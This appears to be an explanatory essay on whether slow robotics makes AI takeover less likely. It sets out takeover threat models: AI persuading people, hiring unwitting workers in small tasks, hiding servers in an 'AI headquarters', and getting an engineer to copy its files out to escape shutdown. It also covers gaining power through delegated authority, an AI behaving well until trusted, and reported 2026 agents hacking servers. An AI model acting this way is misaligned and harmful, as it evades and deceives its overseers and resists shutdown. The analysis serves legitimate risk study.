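# Does slow progress in robotics make AI takeover less likely if no physical force is needed?

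## The argument that slow robots make AI takeover unlikely

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, instead of people, come to hold the power to decide what happens in the world. Researchers have debated the possibility for decades, and the wider public joined in after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of writing. Such systems now write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the worry is about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A small real case came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing unexpectedly got onto the internet and spent days hacking into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

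Robotics has progressed more slowly than AI software, and nobody can try a robot counterpart to ChatGPT at home. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that nearly all the visible progress in AI has been in work that can be done on a computer, while robots with comparable abilities appear mostly in test facilities and demonstration videos.

Some people find this gap comforting because they think an AI that needs people to mend its power lines can't rule them. Their argument rests on a robotics bottleneck, the claim that AI cannot take control until robots can do the physical work that people do now. For example, an AI might break into every bank in a country and take all the money. If a storm then brought down the line that feeds its data centre and the repair crew stayed at home, the AI would have no electricity, because no robot could climb the pole to fix the line.

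### The premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Taking control of the world, and keeping it, requires a great deal of physical work.
2. Only humans or robots can do that work.
3. Humans would not do it for a hostile AI.
4. Robots will not be able to do it for decades.
5. So an AI takeover is decades away.

The logic is fine. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and it matters a good deal which one.

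Premise 1 has support from both camps. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who defends the robotics bottleneck in his newsletter Understanding AI, argues that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, among other things, and a rogue AI would start with none of these three. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which takes the risk of takeover seriously, also holds that many routes to takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. That claim doesn't cover every route, though, and how much new infrastructure an AI would need depends on its goal. An AI that wanted to get rid of people altogether would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations by itself, whereas one that wanted power over people would mainly need them to keep running these things. Line crews, for example, already repair the cables that feed data centres without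 thinking of it as working for an AI.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee discuss a possible exception to premise 2. Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI models can do, suggests that very intelligent systems could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would be neither humans nor robots in the ordinary sense. Lee replies that this might need a different kind of technology, decades away. Even if he is wrong, a person would still have to do the early laboratory work. In a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described in 2022, the AI orders proteins by email and then bribes or persuades a person to mix them in a beaker. The plan therefore still depends on what humans are willing to do.

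The economist Noah Smith gave an early version of premise 3 in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He argued that a chatbot can only talk, so it would have to talk people into destroying themselves or teach them how. He added that destroying humanity would need to be among the first bad things it tried, because people would be on their guard after any earlier attempt. Lee's version is closer to a hope that people would not put up with following an AI's instructions. He grants that if people were willing, an AI could make all the high-level decisions for a society while people with cameras and earpieces carried them out, and he thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people.

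Lee thinks there is an under 10% chance that AI could sustain itself and grow without any human help within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. This is a very demanding milestone, and robots could take over a lot of physical work before AI reaches it. But even if Lee is right and premise 4 is entirely true, the argument can still fail.

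### A route that needs no robots

The argument can fail through a non-physical route, in which people lose control to an AI that commands no robots or weapons and acts through persuasion, money or authority that people have given it. According to MIT Sloan, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI systems that cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

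A less dramatic and perhaps more likely example is a finance ministry that lets an AI system draft its budget. The drafts are good, so the ministry lets it set tax rates too, and after some years no official can check its figures or do the job without it. A minister still signs every order, and human inspectors collect the taxes, so the system needs no robots. It would also need none if human police or soldiers enforced its decisions because they were following orders.

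This is an objection to premise 3, the claim that humans would not do the work, and not to premise 4. Someone can believe that robots will stay clumsy for fifty years and still expect people to lose control in ten. The word "hostile" matters because people can refuse to help a hostile AI only if they know that they are helping an AI and that it is hostile. A reader of Understanding AI gave Lee the example of a person who, today, can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities that person will never visit. An electrician hired this way sees only an address and a payment. Other people might know who was paying them and take the money anyway.

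Some plans that use human help still end in physical force. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky answers the objection that AI has no body partly by saying that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. These allies would rent servers and buy property. But in his account this is a step toward building weapons, and by "defeat" he means that everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. His scenario still contradicts premise 3.

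In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, considers both physical and non-physical ways an AI might overcome armed forces. It could seize their weapons or build its own, perhaps by persuading people to do the manufacturing. It could also threaten, extort or cajole leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, which would not require the AI to control any weapons. Steckler thinks all of these plans are improbable. His evidence is mostly that much military equipment sits offline under physical guard and that people have to operate it. This is good evidence against an AI stealing an army, but it bears much less on whether an AI could influence the people who give the army its orders.

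If a misaligned AI could use either robots or humans, the physical obstacle to takeover lasts only until robots could do the necessary work or enough humans would do it, whichever comes first. If enough humans would do it in 2035, delaying capable robots from 2040 to 2080 would not make the obstacle last any longer.

Nobody knows these dates, so it may be better to think in probabilities. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the two routes are independent and each has a 10% chance of leading to takeover in some fixed period, the total chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If slow progress in robotics cuts the robot route to 1%, the total falls to about 11%. That reduction is worth having, but most of the remaining danger comes through people. If the human route starts at 1% instead, the same delay in robotics cuts the total from about 11% to 2%. How reassuring slow robotics is therefore depends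 heavily on the chance of takeover through people.

That number depends on AI systems' capacity for persuasion, strategic planning and economic agency. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. Strategic planning is making long plans, and revising them, against other actors who have their own aims and may resist. Economic agency is earning, holding and spending money, making contracts and hiring others without human direction. Karnofsky's list of "cognitive superpowers", taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes counterparts to all three, along with hacking and weapons research. Karnofsky would worry even about AI systems with roughly human rather than superhuman skills, if there were enough of them and they worked together.

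### Losing control without dying

"Takeover" can mean either of two outcomes, which require very different things from robots. Extermination is the killing of all humans. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone is killed.

In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however intelligent the planner is. This is a serious objection to that scenario, but it hardly applies to an AI that takes over and leaves the people and factories where they are.

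In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Noah Smith describes a future like that of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs run civilisation and look after a humanity that is mostly of no use to them. Everyone is alive and comfortable, but they would still be disempowered if they could not take decision-making back from the AIs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also say that permanent disempowerment is compatible with survival and even with material prosperity.

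*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Chin and colleagues care more about people losing control of the things they want, such as a dependable supply of food, than about people losing control of the AI, which they observe is what most writers on the subject discuss. Either loss can happen without the other. A government might fail to catch a rogue program on the internet and still run the country well, or it might have an AI that obeys every instruction and no longer be able to decide anything without it. Their concept is broader than disempowerment because it includes partial losses and losses that people later recover from.

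Chin and colleagues also summarise three mechanisms that the philosopher Adam Bales has described. Under domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Under incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. Under disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Domination might require robots or soldiers, but disenfranchisement could come about through a long series of procurement decisions.

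The argument from slow robots has a gap even if premise 3 is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. Passive loss of control doesn't require a hostile AI that people could refuse. People keep doing the physical work because it is their job, while AI systems make more of the decisions.

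### What "reassuring" could mean

Suppose robots do stay limited for decades. There are at least three things a person might mean by calling this reassuring.

People who make this argument might mean that takeover is impossible without robots. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, because a single workable non-physical route would disprove it. Cotra rejects it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control while still needing humans for key physical tasks.

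Or they might mean that takeover comes later. Smith wrote in Noahpinion in 2026 that robotics is "still fairly rudimentary" and that AI will need humans as its agents in the physical world for years, which leaves time to prepare for a robot uprising. Steckler adds that the world would grow more alert to the danger while the physical bottlenecks lasted. A delay is valuable if people use it, but slow robotics delays only the routes to takeover that need robots. Smith is more worried about AI than he was in 2023, mainly because of a danger that doesn't depend on better robots. He now fears that a terrorist could use AI to design viruses and hack automated laboratories into making them.

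Finally, they might mean that people could reverse a takeover for as long as the AI still depended on them, by refusing to work or by switching it off. On this view, an AI might gain a great deal of power but could not keep it. If that is right, people would not have been disempowered, since disempowerment is lasting by definition. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing authority to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The danger arises when these no longer offer a realistic way back. The AI's dependence on human labour helps only if enough people can recognise the problem, act together, and withstand the effects of stopping work.

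Lee disagrees with Karnofsky about whether takeover is possible, specifically whether an AI without a body could get enough people to help it. Lee and Cotra differ by some decades on timing. They are closer on whether an AI could first direct a society of willing humans, though they disagree about whether the humans would stand for it. Cotra thinks robotics determines when AI could do without people entirely, which she calls self-sufficient AI, but that control could pass to AI before that.

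## The view that AI cannot take control without robots

Timothy B. Lee has defended the view that robotics is a bottleneck in two articles for Understanding AI, in long exchanges with readers in the comments, and in his debate with Ajeya Cotra. He mainly wants to refute one takeover scenario, in which an AI system rapidly surpasses human intelligence and overpowers humanity before anyone can respond. His opponents, whom he calls "singularists", call this a fast takeoff.

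Lee accepts that AI may become extremely clever but denies that cleverness is enough to take control. A comment under his 2023 article illustrates this with the European conquest of the Americas. The Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they met, but they brought diseases, muskets and cannons. A party that landed with no tools would have needed decades to make its first gun. On this view, an AI that has just escaped onto the internet is like the party with no tools.

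### Keeping the computers running

An AI runs on computers that need constant maintenance. Somebody has to repair overhead power lines and underground fibre-optic cables, replace failed servers, and drive the trucks that bring spare parts. Lee listed these jobs in 2023 and wrote that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to do them. In his debate with Cotra, he added mining, logging, climbing telephone poles, and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect fibres.

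These jobs are also scattered across the world, so a hostile AI could not gather a few loyal workers in a compound and rely on their labour. Lee points out that if the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the job. Cotra asked him whether a thousand unskilled people taking instructions through earpieces might be enough if robots did everything else. Lee thought the number was more like tens of millions. Cotra also guesses that tens of millions of people sustain AI systems today, so the two hardly disagree about the present.

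How much maintenance an AI needs depends on how much computing power it tries to keep. An unattended electricity grid would probably fail within days, but a solar panel can last thirty years and can power a computer without the grid. A future AI that could run on modest hardware might survive the loss of the grid and rebuild slowly with a few robots and scavenged parts. That possibility matters mostly for scenarios in which an AI exterminates people, because an AI seeking power over people would still need everything on Lee's list done.

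This is the strongest part of Lee's case, but it lists things that people already do for wages every day.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished overnight, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this is tacit knowledge, learned on the job and never written down. Lee thinks the same is true of industries throughout the economy.

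In the discussion under his later article in Understanding AI, Lee says that an AI could ask workers for what they know, but not much faster than a human could. The information is scattered across an organisation, and workers couldn't put some of it into words. If a stranger kept sending a company's staff oddly specific questions, they would discuss them with each other and the company would tell them to stop answering. A reader replied that large organisations are not known for resisting phishing, in which a fraudster tricks employees with fake messages. That's true, but a phishing attack needs only one careless person to click once, while learning to run a chip factory this way would need many people to give correct answers for months.

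Cotra has two replies to the story of the vanished staff. First, by the time it mattered, companies would already have trained AI systems on this know-how, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job would be profitable. The companies would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Second, AI systems might become good enough at learning in general to rediscover the know-how they needed. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

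Lee wasn't sure about the profits. He expected chip factories to have automated most of their routine work already and to keep people mainly for fixing machines. But he and Cotra agreed that building more factories would be very profitable, since AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Their moderator, Clara Collier, then raised what looks like a bigger problem for Cotra's first reply. A chip factory depends on thousands of upstream suppliers, and nobody has much reason to train an AI on the habits of each one. Cotra answered by pointing to general-purpose robotics. Developers taught language models to code, write essays and answer history questions all at once by training them on a very broad range of text, and she expects physical skills to come in a similar way.

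So training on existing know-how is a good answer for chip factories but a weaker one for an obscure valve supplier. Trial and error could work for the valves, but it takes time and wastes many of them. Either way, Cotra is explaining how an AI could manage after the staff have gone. Lee's thought experiment removes the people, as extermination would. If a takeover instead left the engineers in Taiwan alive and working, the AI wouldn't need to learn their jobs.

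Some facts about the physical world haven't been discovered yet, and the writer Sarah Constantin argues in *Rethinking AI* that mastering that world requires interacting with it. She thinks papers, manuals and diagrams contain too little of the relevant information for an AI to invent things that work on the first try. She is willing to bet that no drug will reach clinical trials unless somebody has tested it in vitro, meaning in laboratory glassware, before trying it on animals.

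Lee makes the same argument about rockets. A million AI systems, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, would finish a design much sooner than human engineers, but somebody would still have to build the rocket and test it. Every simulation leaves things out, and only a physical test can show whether they mattered. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specifications. One of Lee's readers objected that nobody builds trial skyscrapers, because engineers already have enough data to get a new design right the first time. A superintelligent AI could still run some tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people. The skyscraper is a fair example, but architects can learn from more than a century of earlier skyscrapers, and nobody has that kind of record for a new type of weapon. The need for experiments probably slows an AI that tries to gain power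 by inventing new technology, but it does little to slow one that relies on email, contracts and bank transfers, which already work.

Constantin's argument doesn't depend on robots, since a laboratory technician can run an experiment for an AI as well as for a human boss. She used to think nobody would pay to develop AI-trained robots, because they couldn't compete on price with conventional industrial ones. She changed her mind after investors put $675 million into one robot company, Figure AI, and reportedly close to $300 million into another, Skild, and wrote that she felt "a little silly". She has also withdrawn much of her 2023 essay on why she was not an "AI doomer", and now expects the industry to build fully intelligent minds sooner or later, but she still holds her view about experiments.

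### The last few per cent of a job

Lee doesn't expect robots to take over whole jobs for a long time. In a typical factory, a simple machine fixed to the floor can do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid robot and is easier to repair, needing only a person to bring it the box of parts. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then expand that arrangement. He watches humanoid robots in particular because only a machine that can take a person's place is likely to eliminate the final 1% of human work.

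To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ten million people do the physical work that AI systems depend on, and machines take over 99% of every job. The remaining work would fill 100,000 full-time jobs, or a million if production then grew tenfold. The number of workers needed would be even higher, because people can't share out the remaining work efficiently. One per cent of an eight-hour shift is about five minutes, and a worker who spends five minutes unjamming a machine in Chile can't spend the rest of the day doing the same in Taiwan.

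The last per cent may shrink. Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs. Cotra argues that once the number of necessary people falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group whom it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Near-complete automation could therefore leave an AI dependent on people while making it much easier to coerce or recruit enough of them. Nobody has counted how many people would be needed, but Lee doubts that the number will fall that far because the work is so spread out.

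This argument is an awkward defence of the robotics bottleneck. If Lee is right, machines will do nearly all the work in factories, mines and warehouses for decades, and people will do the rest, quite possibly on instructions from software. An AI that took control during those decades would already have human workers in place to do what the machines could not.

### Hiding a robot army

In Holden Karnofsky's scenario in Cold Takes, AI systems develop enough military technology to overpower civilisation. Lee responded in a comment under his 2023 article (the comment is unsigned, but the writer calls the article "my piece"). He grants the AI a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asks what it would do next.

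An AI can't just start building killer-robot factories. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The AI also needs a large, skilled workforce, who will work out what they are making, and some of them will tell the government. It could avoid inspectors on a remote Pacific island, but it would have to build a port and an airport there, which might take years. The United States would probably notice a stream of deliveries to an uninhabited island. Small secret workshops around the world could make plenty of rifles, but Lee thinks a global war takes heavy equipment, which needs larger sites.

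Even governments that can work openly take years to build major weapons. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI working in secret would presumably take longer, and it would have to keep its trillion dollars where no government could freeze it.

Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't. His argument also has a more ordinary weakness, which is that visibility stops a project only if the people who see it object. A company that makes drones for a defence ministry applies for permits, introduces its chief executive and recruits openly. Its staff know what they are building. If the company came to rely on an AI for its planning, they would have nothing to report.

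One reader suggested that an AI wouldn't need secret factories because it could take over systems that people already obey out of habit. Workers in an Amazon warehouse follow the system's packing instructions, and millions of drivers follow Google Maps. In a reply that is apparently Lee's, the writer called these good examples but had trouble seeing how to get from traffic jams and toy drones to ruling the world. The reader answered that making it harder for certain people to vote might be enough. The next reply was that AI might well have unpredictable effects on politics, but that this is "a very different claim" from human extinction. The two claims are different, and Lee's objections to secret armies don't address the one about politics.

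### Slow institutions instead of slow robots

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are about as calm as Lee, but their reasons have little to do with robots. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new AI method has no economic effect until somebody turns it into a product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners saw the big gains only after redesigning their buildings around the production line.

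Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They argue that takeover depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people can stop capable systems from acquiring too much of it. They suggest audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and the computer security rule of giving each system access only to what its task requires. They also expect ordinary adoption to weed out dangerous systems, because an AI has to do well at less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

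Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions addresses the non-physical route much more directly than Lee's list of repairs does. They also predict that AI will not become meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about institutions, people could keep control even if excellent robots were common.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on institutions keeping their authority, but they also give a reason to doubt that this will happen. If a person has to approve every AI decision, they write, either the approval becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer looser forms of oversight, and they expect businesses to avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many mistakes. That may hold while mistakes are frequent, but it is less reassuring about a system that rarely makes one, like the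 budget-drafting AI that a finance ministry gradually stops checking. Weeding out systems that misbehave in small jobs also does nothing about one that behaves well until it has a big job. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, whereas people who fear takeover think developers may fail to solve it in time. The essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission if the subject is takeover.

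Slow adoption of AI mainly delays the kind of takeover in which institutions hand over their authority one decision at a time. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that their argument about jobs is separate from their argument about misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were writing about human attackers, but the same presumably applies to a rogue AI that steals money or breaks into computers.

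### Does AI need robots, or only the work?

One way to test these arguments is to imagine two worlds. In one, excellent robots are everywhere, but no human will help a hostile AI. In the other, there are no useful robots, but many people will work for the AI, whether or not they know what it is. The table shows what would happen to each obstacle in each world.

| Obstacle | Excellent robots, no human help | Willing people, no robots |
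|---|---|---|
| Repairs to power lines, cables and servers | Disappears | Disappears |
| Unwritten know-how | Remains until the AI learns it | Mostly disappears, if the people who have it keep working |
| The last few per cent of jobs | Disappears only if robots can do all of it | Disappears |
| Physical experiments | Still take time | Still take time |
| People noticing a large project | Remains | Remains for a secret army, but not for ordinary business |
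| Slow and cautious institutions | Remains | Remains until they hand over authority |

None of these obstacles requires robots in particular, because willing people could remove any that excellent robots could, and people would be better at supplying unwritten know-how. Lee and the other sceptics give good evidence that an AI would need an enormous amount of physical work done, but they haven't shown that robots would have to do it.

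Lee's conclusion that an AI would need robots for physical work depends on people refusing to do that work for it. He hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI, and he also argues that an AI would struggle to persuade them. People are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker, he says, and talking in person works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI starts out with no friends and can't meet anyone face to face, so it would be at a huge disadvantage in winning people over to a plan for taking over the world. That may be true, but a line crew doesn't have to support such a plan to mend a cable, because all it needs is a work order and a wage.

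### Keeping AI away from the controls

Lee finds it entirely plausible that people who put AI in charge of everything will be in trouble if it turns against them. He therefore recommends keeping AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, rather than trying to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. He concedes that people may lack the foresight and discipline to keep AI out of these systems.

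One of his readers objected that keeping AI out of the physical world would sacrifice a great deal of productivity, and that making AI systems want what people want would sacrifice less, if anyone can work out how. Another proposed banning robots dexterous enough to do human repair work. Someone else suggested allowing repair robots as long as an operator on the spot controlled them, but the reader who had proposed the ban thought a dexterous robot would be easier to recognise than a hidden internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences against misaligned AI to lie outside the AI, in tougher infrastructure and better computer security.

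Lee's rule is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with the idea that AI can't take control without robots. He wants AI kept away from the software that runs an electricity grid, even though that software isn't a robot. The rule may also be too narrow, since a system that drafts a country's budget isn't a weapon and few people would think of it as infrastructure.

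## The view that people would do the physical work for an AI

Holden Karnofsky thinks an AI with no body would find people willing to work for it, whereas Lee thinks it would struggle to. In his 2022 essay for Cold Takes, Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems might turn on people. He supposes that "for some weird reason" humans keep building systems that team up to overthrow humanity, and considers whether those systems could succeed.

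He thinks AI systems only about as clever as people could win because there would be so many of them, and he says more about these than about superintelligent AI.

### Several hundred million remote workers

Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company trains the first AI system that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so after training, the company can use the same machines to run a great many copies.

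To work out how many, he borrows from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that one copy then uses 10^14 FLOP per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million copies working for a year each. Karnofsky puts that at 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which is about 5 billion. The copies would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one. They could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, which he thinks could quickly increase their number to billions.

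The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. If her figure is right and nothing else changes, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would give a larger number than his, because training the system would also have taken more computing power. But even 30 million skilled workers who never slept would be alarming, so the argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

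The argument depends much more on the copies cooperating against people. Karnofsky says little about how they would do this, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other. If they did cooperate, it wouldn't help that rival companies and governments each had their own AI systems, because all those systems would be on the same side. He doesn't expect early misbehaviour to give enough warning either. People who hate their government mostly don't revolt until they see a real chance of success, and he thinks AI systems might wait in the same way. But if most of the copies stayed loyal to their users, their numbers would give humanity an enormous workforce.

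Karnofsky is also counting remote AI workers, and even 300 million of them couldn't do the physical repairs Lee lists, such as splicing cables.

He replies by imagining a planet of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as the people on Earth and multiplying fast, who want to bring down civilisation here and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks this should worry us even though they could not physically act on Earth, since they could still trade shares, write software, break into company networks and hire people. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a body is essential. However, people on Earth could do nothing to the other planet, whereas the owners of an AI's computers can cut the power.

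Karnofsky sees this problem, and much of his essay's appendix covers how AI systems could get round it. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers without anyone shutting them off. Human allies could rent or buy it in their own names, so the authorities would see nothing unusual. Or the AI systems could stay on a company's servers and only pretend to do the company's work. Nobody has to turn up in person to rent a server, and an AI could sign the contract and wire the money itself. He thinks even one escaped AI might manage this, starting with a few hacked servers and growing into what looked from outside like a group of people renting computers to trade shares.

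All of this still requires people to help. There are at least three ways an AI might get them to do so.

### Persuading or deceiving allies

An AI that wanted allies would first look for someone who had something it needed, such as a password, a vote or a spare building. It would find out what that person cared about and give them a reason to help, which might be a true promise, a lie or a threat. Then it would ask for something small and use what it gained to approach the next person.

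Suppose a company plans to switch off an old model that one of its engineers has grown fond of. The model convinces the engineer that the decision is cruel and asks for help copying its files to a rented server. The engineer knows an AI is asking, but is wrong about what the AI will do next.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considered software that would make this easier. Weak versions of some of it already existed, such as the recommendation systems that choose what news people see. He also imagined a "coach" that would read your past conversations with someone and tell you how to win them over. Such tools could learn which approach works on which kind of person from millions of conversations, more than any human propagandist has had. Kokotajlo thought even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

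The essay's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", suggests a stronger claim than this. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) One reader pointed out that Kokotajlo was mostly describing people who use AI to spread their ideologies, which isn't what "AI takeover" usually means. Kokotajlo replied that this part of the title had been a mistake. He had also written in the essay that he expected slow progress, improving defences and a modest decline in society's ability to work out what is true, rather than AI propaganda driving the world insane. He worried that even a modest decline would make people slower to notice the dangers of AI and deal with them.

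In the same discussion, Kokotajlo described a case much closer to a takeover, in which a very persuasive AI gets people to conquer the world for it. The soldiers, managers, engineers and accountants are all human, so it looks like one group of humans defeating the others. He would still call this an AI takeover, because the winners would be serving the AI's goals.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, cites history as evidence that this could work. It responds to a friend's argument that power is like an efficient market, in which people notice new ways of grabbing it and push back. It argues that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon succeeded anyway, so an AI could pick an ambitious human and help that person do the same. Most such people fail, but an AI could back many of them and drop the ones who got nowhere. With invented numbers, if each of a hundred candidates had an independent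 1% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The candidates wouldn't be independent, though, because if the public learned that an AI was behind one, people would start looking for it behind the others. The historical examples show that a person can get millions of people to obey, but the AI would also have the difficult task of keeping that person obedient to it, and a dictator with a loyal army is well placed to shut it down. The post suggests starting with the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and whose products reach an enormous number of people. That may be an easier first step, but the AI would still have to keep them obedient.

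One commenter expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before it became superhuman at persuasion, because evolution selected humans much more strongly for persuading each other. Later evidence counts against this, at least for text. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere found that AI systems persuade people more reliably than expert humans do. However, changing someone's view of a policy or how much they donate is very different from recruiting them into a coup.

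### Paying people who need not know

People who would never join a conspiracy might still accept an ordinary job that helps one. To use them, an AI would earn or steal money, split its plan into small tasks and hire a different stranger for each. Suppose it needs computers that its developer doesn't know about. It pays one person to lease a storeroom, an electrician to upgrade the power supply, a courier to deliver the servers and a technician to plug them in. Each job is ordinary, and none of the four workers has any reason to ask what the others did.

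Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, examines the legal side of this in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). In law, an "innocent agent" is someone unknowingly used by another person to commit a crime. An innocent agent is generally not liable, and responsibility moves up to whoever coordinated the work. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a forum post, warns that if an AI did the coordinating, there might be nobody to hold responsible. It also gives the Louvre burglary as an example without AI. The thieves used a crane, and the crane company had so little to fear from the law that it made advertisements about the burglary.

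An AI that hires someone gains everything that person can do, including driving, lifting and walking into a building, as Help Net Security points out in *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, an article about Krook's paper and a website where AI agents can hire people. Hiring people would get around the robotics bottleneck. An AI with a bank account could send a plumber to walk into an unfamiliar building and fix something, which engineers have spent decades trying to build a machine to do.

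The method works best when each task is small and looks ordinary by itself. It would be much less useful for the secret weapons factories that Lee discusses, because thousands of people working in the same building will talk to each other about what they are doing. An AI also can't easily tell from a distance whether a stranger has done a job properly, and it has to keep paying for as long as it needs the work.

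Some people might knowingly work for an AI. In an interview, Carl Shulman, who also advised Karnofsky on his essay, described car factories switching to making humanoid robots and a time when workers are valued more for physical labor than for thinking. A forum user who had read the interview asked others, in *Would you take a job making humanoid robots for an AGI?*, what hourly wage they would want. One person who replied was unlikely to take a factory job but had already worked in robotics. If enough people accepted such jobs, they would be building the robots that end the AI's need for human workers.

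### Acting through delegated authority

An AI with delegated authority doesn't need its own allies or money, because the institution that delegated the authority has already hired people and given them a reason to follow instructions. Like the finance ministry that uses an AI to draft its budget, the institution checks the AI's work less often and hands it bigger decisions, until no one on staff could do the job without it. Employees then carry out the AI's decisions because those decisions count as their employer's.

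Suppose a storm brings down the power line to a data centre, and the electricity company uses an AI to schedule its repair crews. If the AI were trying to keep the data centre running, it could put that repair at the top of the list. A crew would go there first, as it would for any other job at the top of the list, and a few streets might wait longer for power.

Institutions would have reasons besides saving money to go along with this. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a decision by a system with a known objective can look more legitimate than the same decision by an official who uses personal judgement. People would then trust the system most in fields too complicated for them to check, where a mistake or a hidden goal would be hardest to find.

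*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. Its advice would usually be good, so following it would be sensible, and it would be hard to notice the rare occasion when something was wrong with it. Democracies have mostly survived their governments' reliance on biased human experts, but those experts contradict each other, and a minister can replace one. If copies of the same AI advised every ministry, a minister who sought a second opinion might get it from the same AI.

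*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power into five kinds: economic power, power over knowledge, power over the stories people hear, authority that rests on consent, and physical power. Delegation could give an AI some of each of the first four. It might also give an AI physical power indirectly, since most of the world's physical power consists of soldiers and police who take instructions from someone in authority. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that people who lose their economic leverage will also lose political influence.

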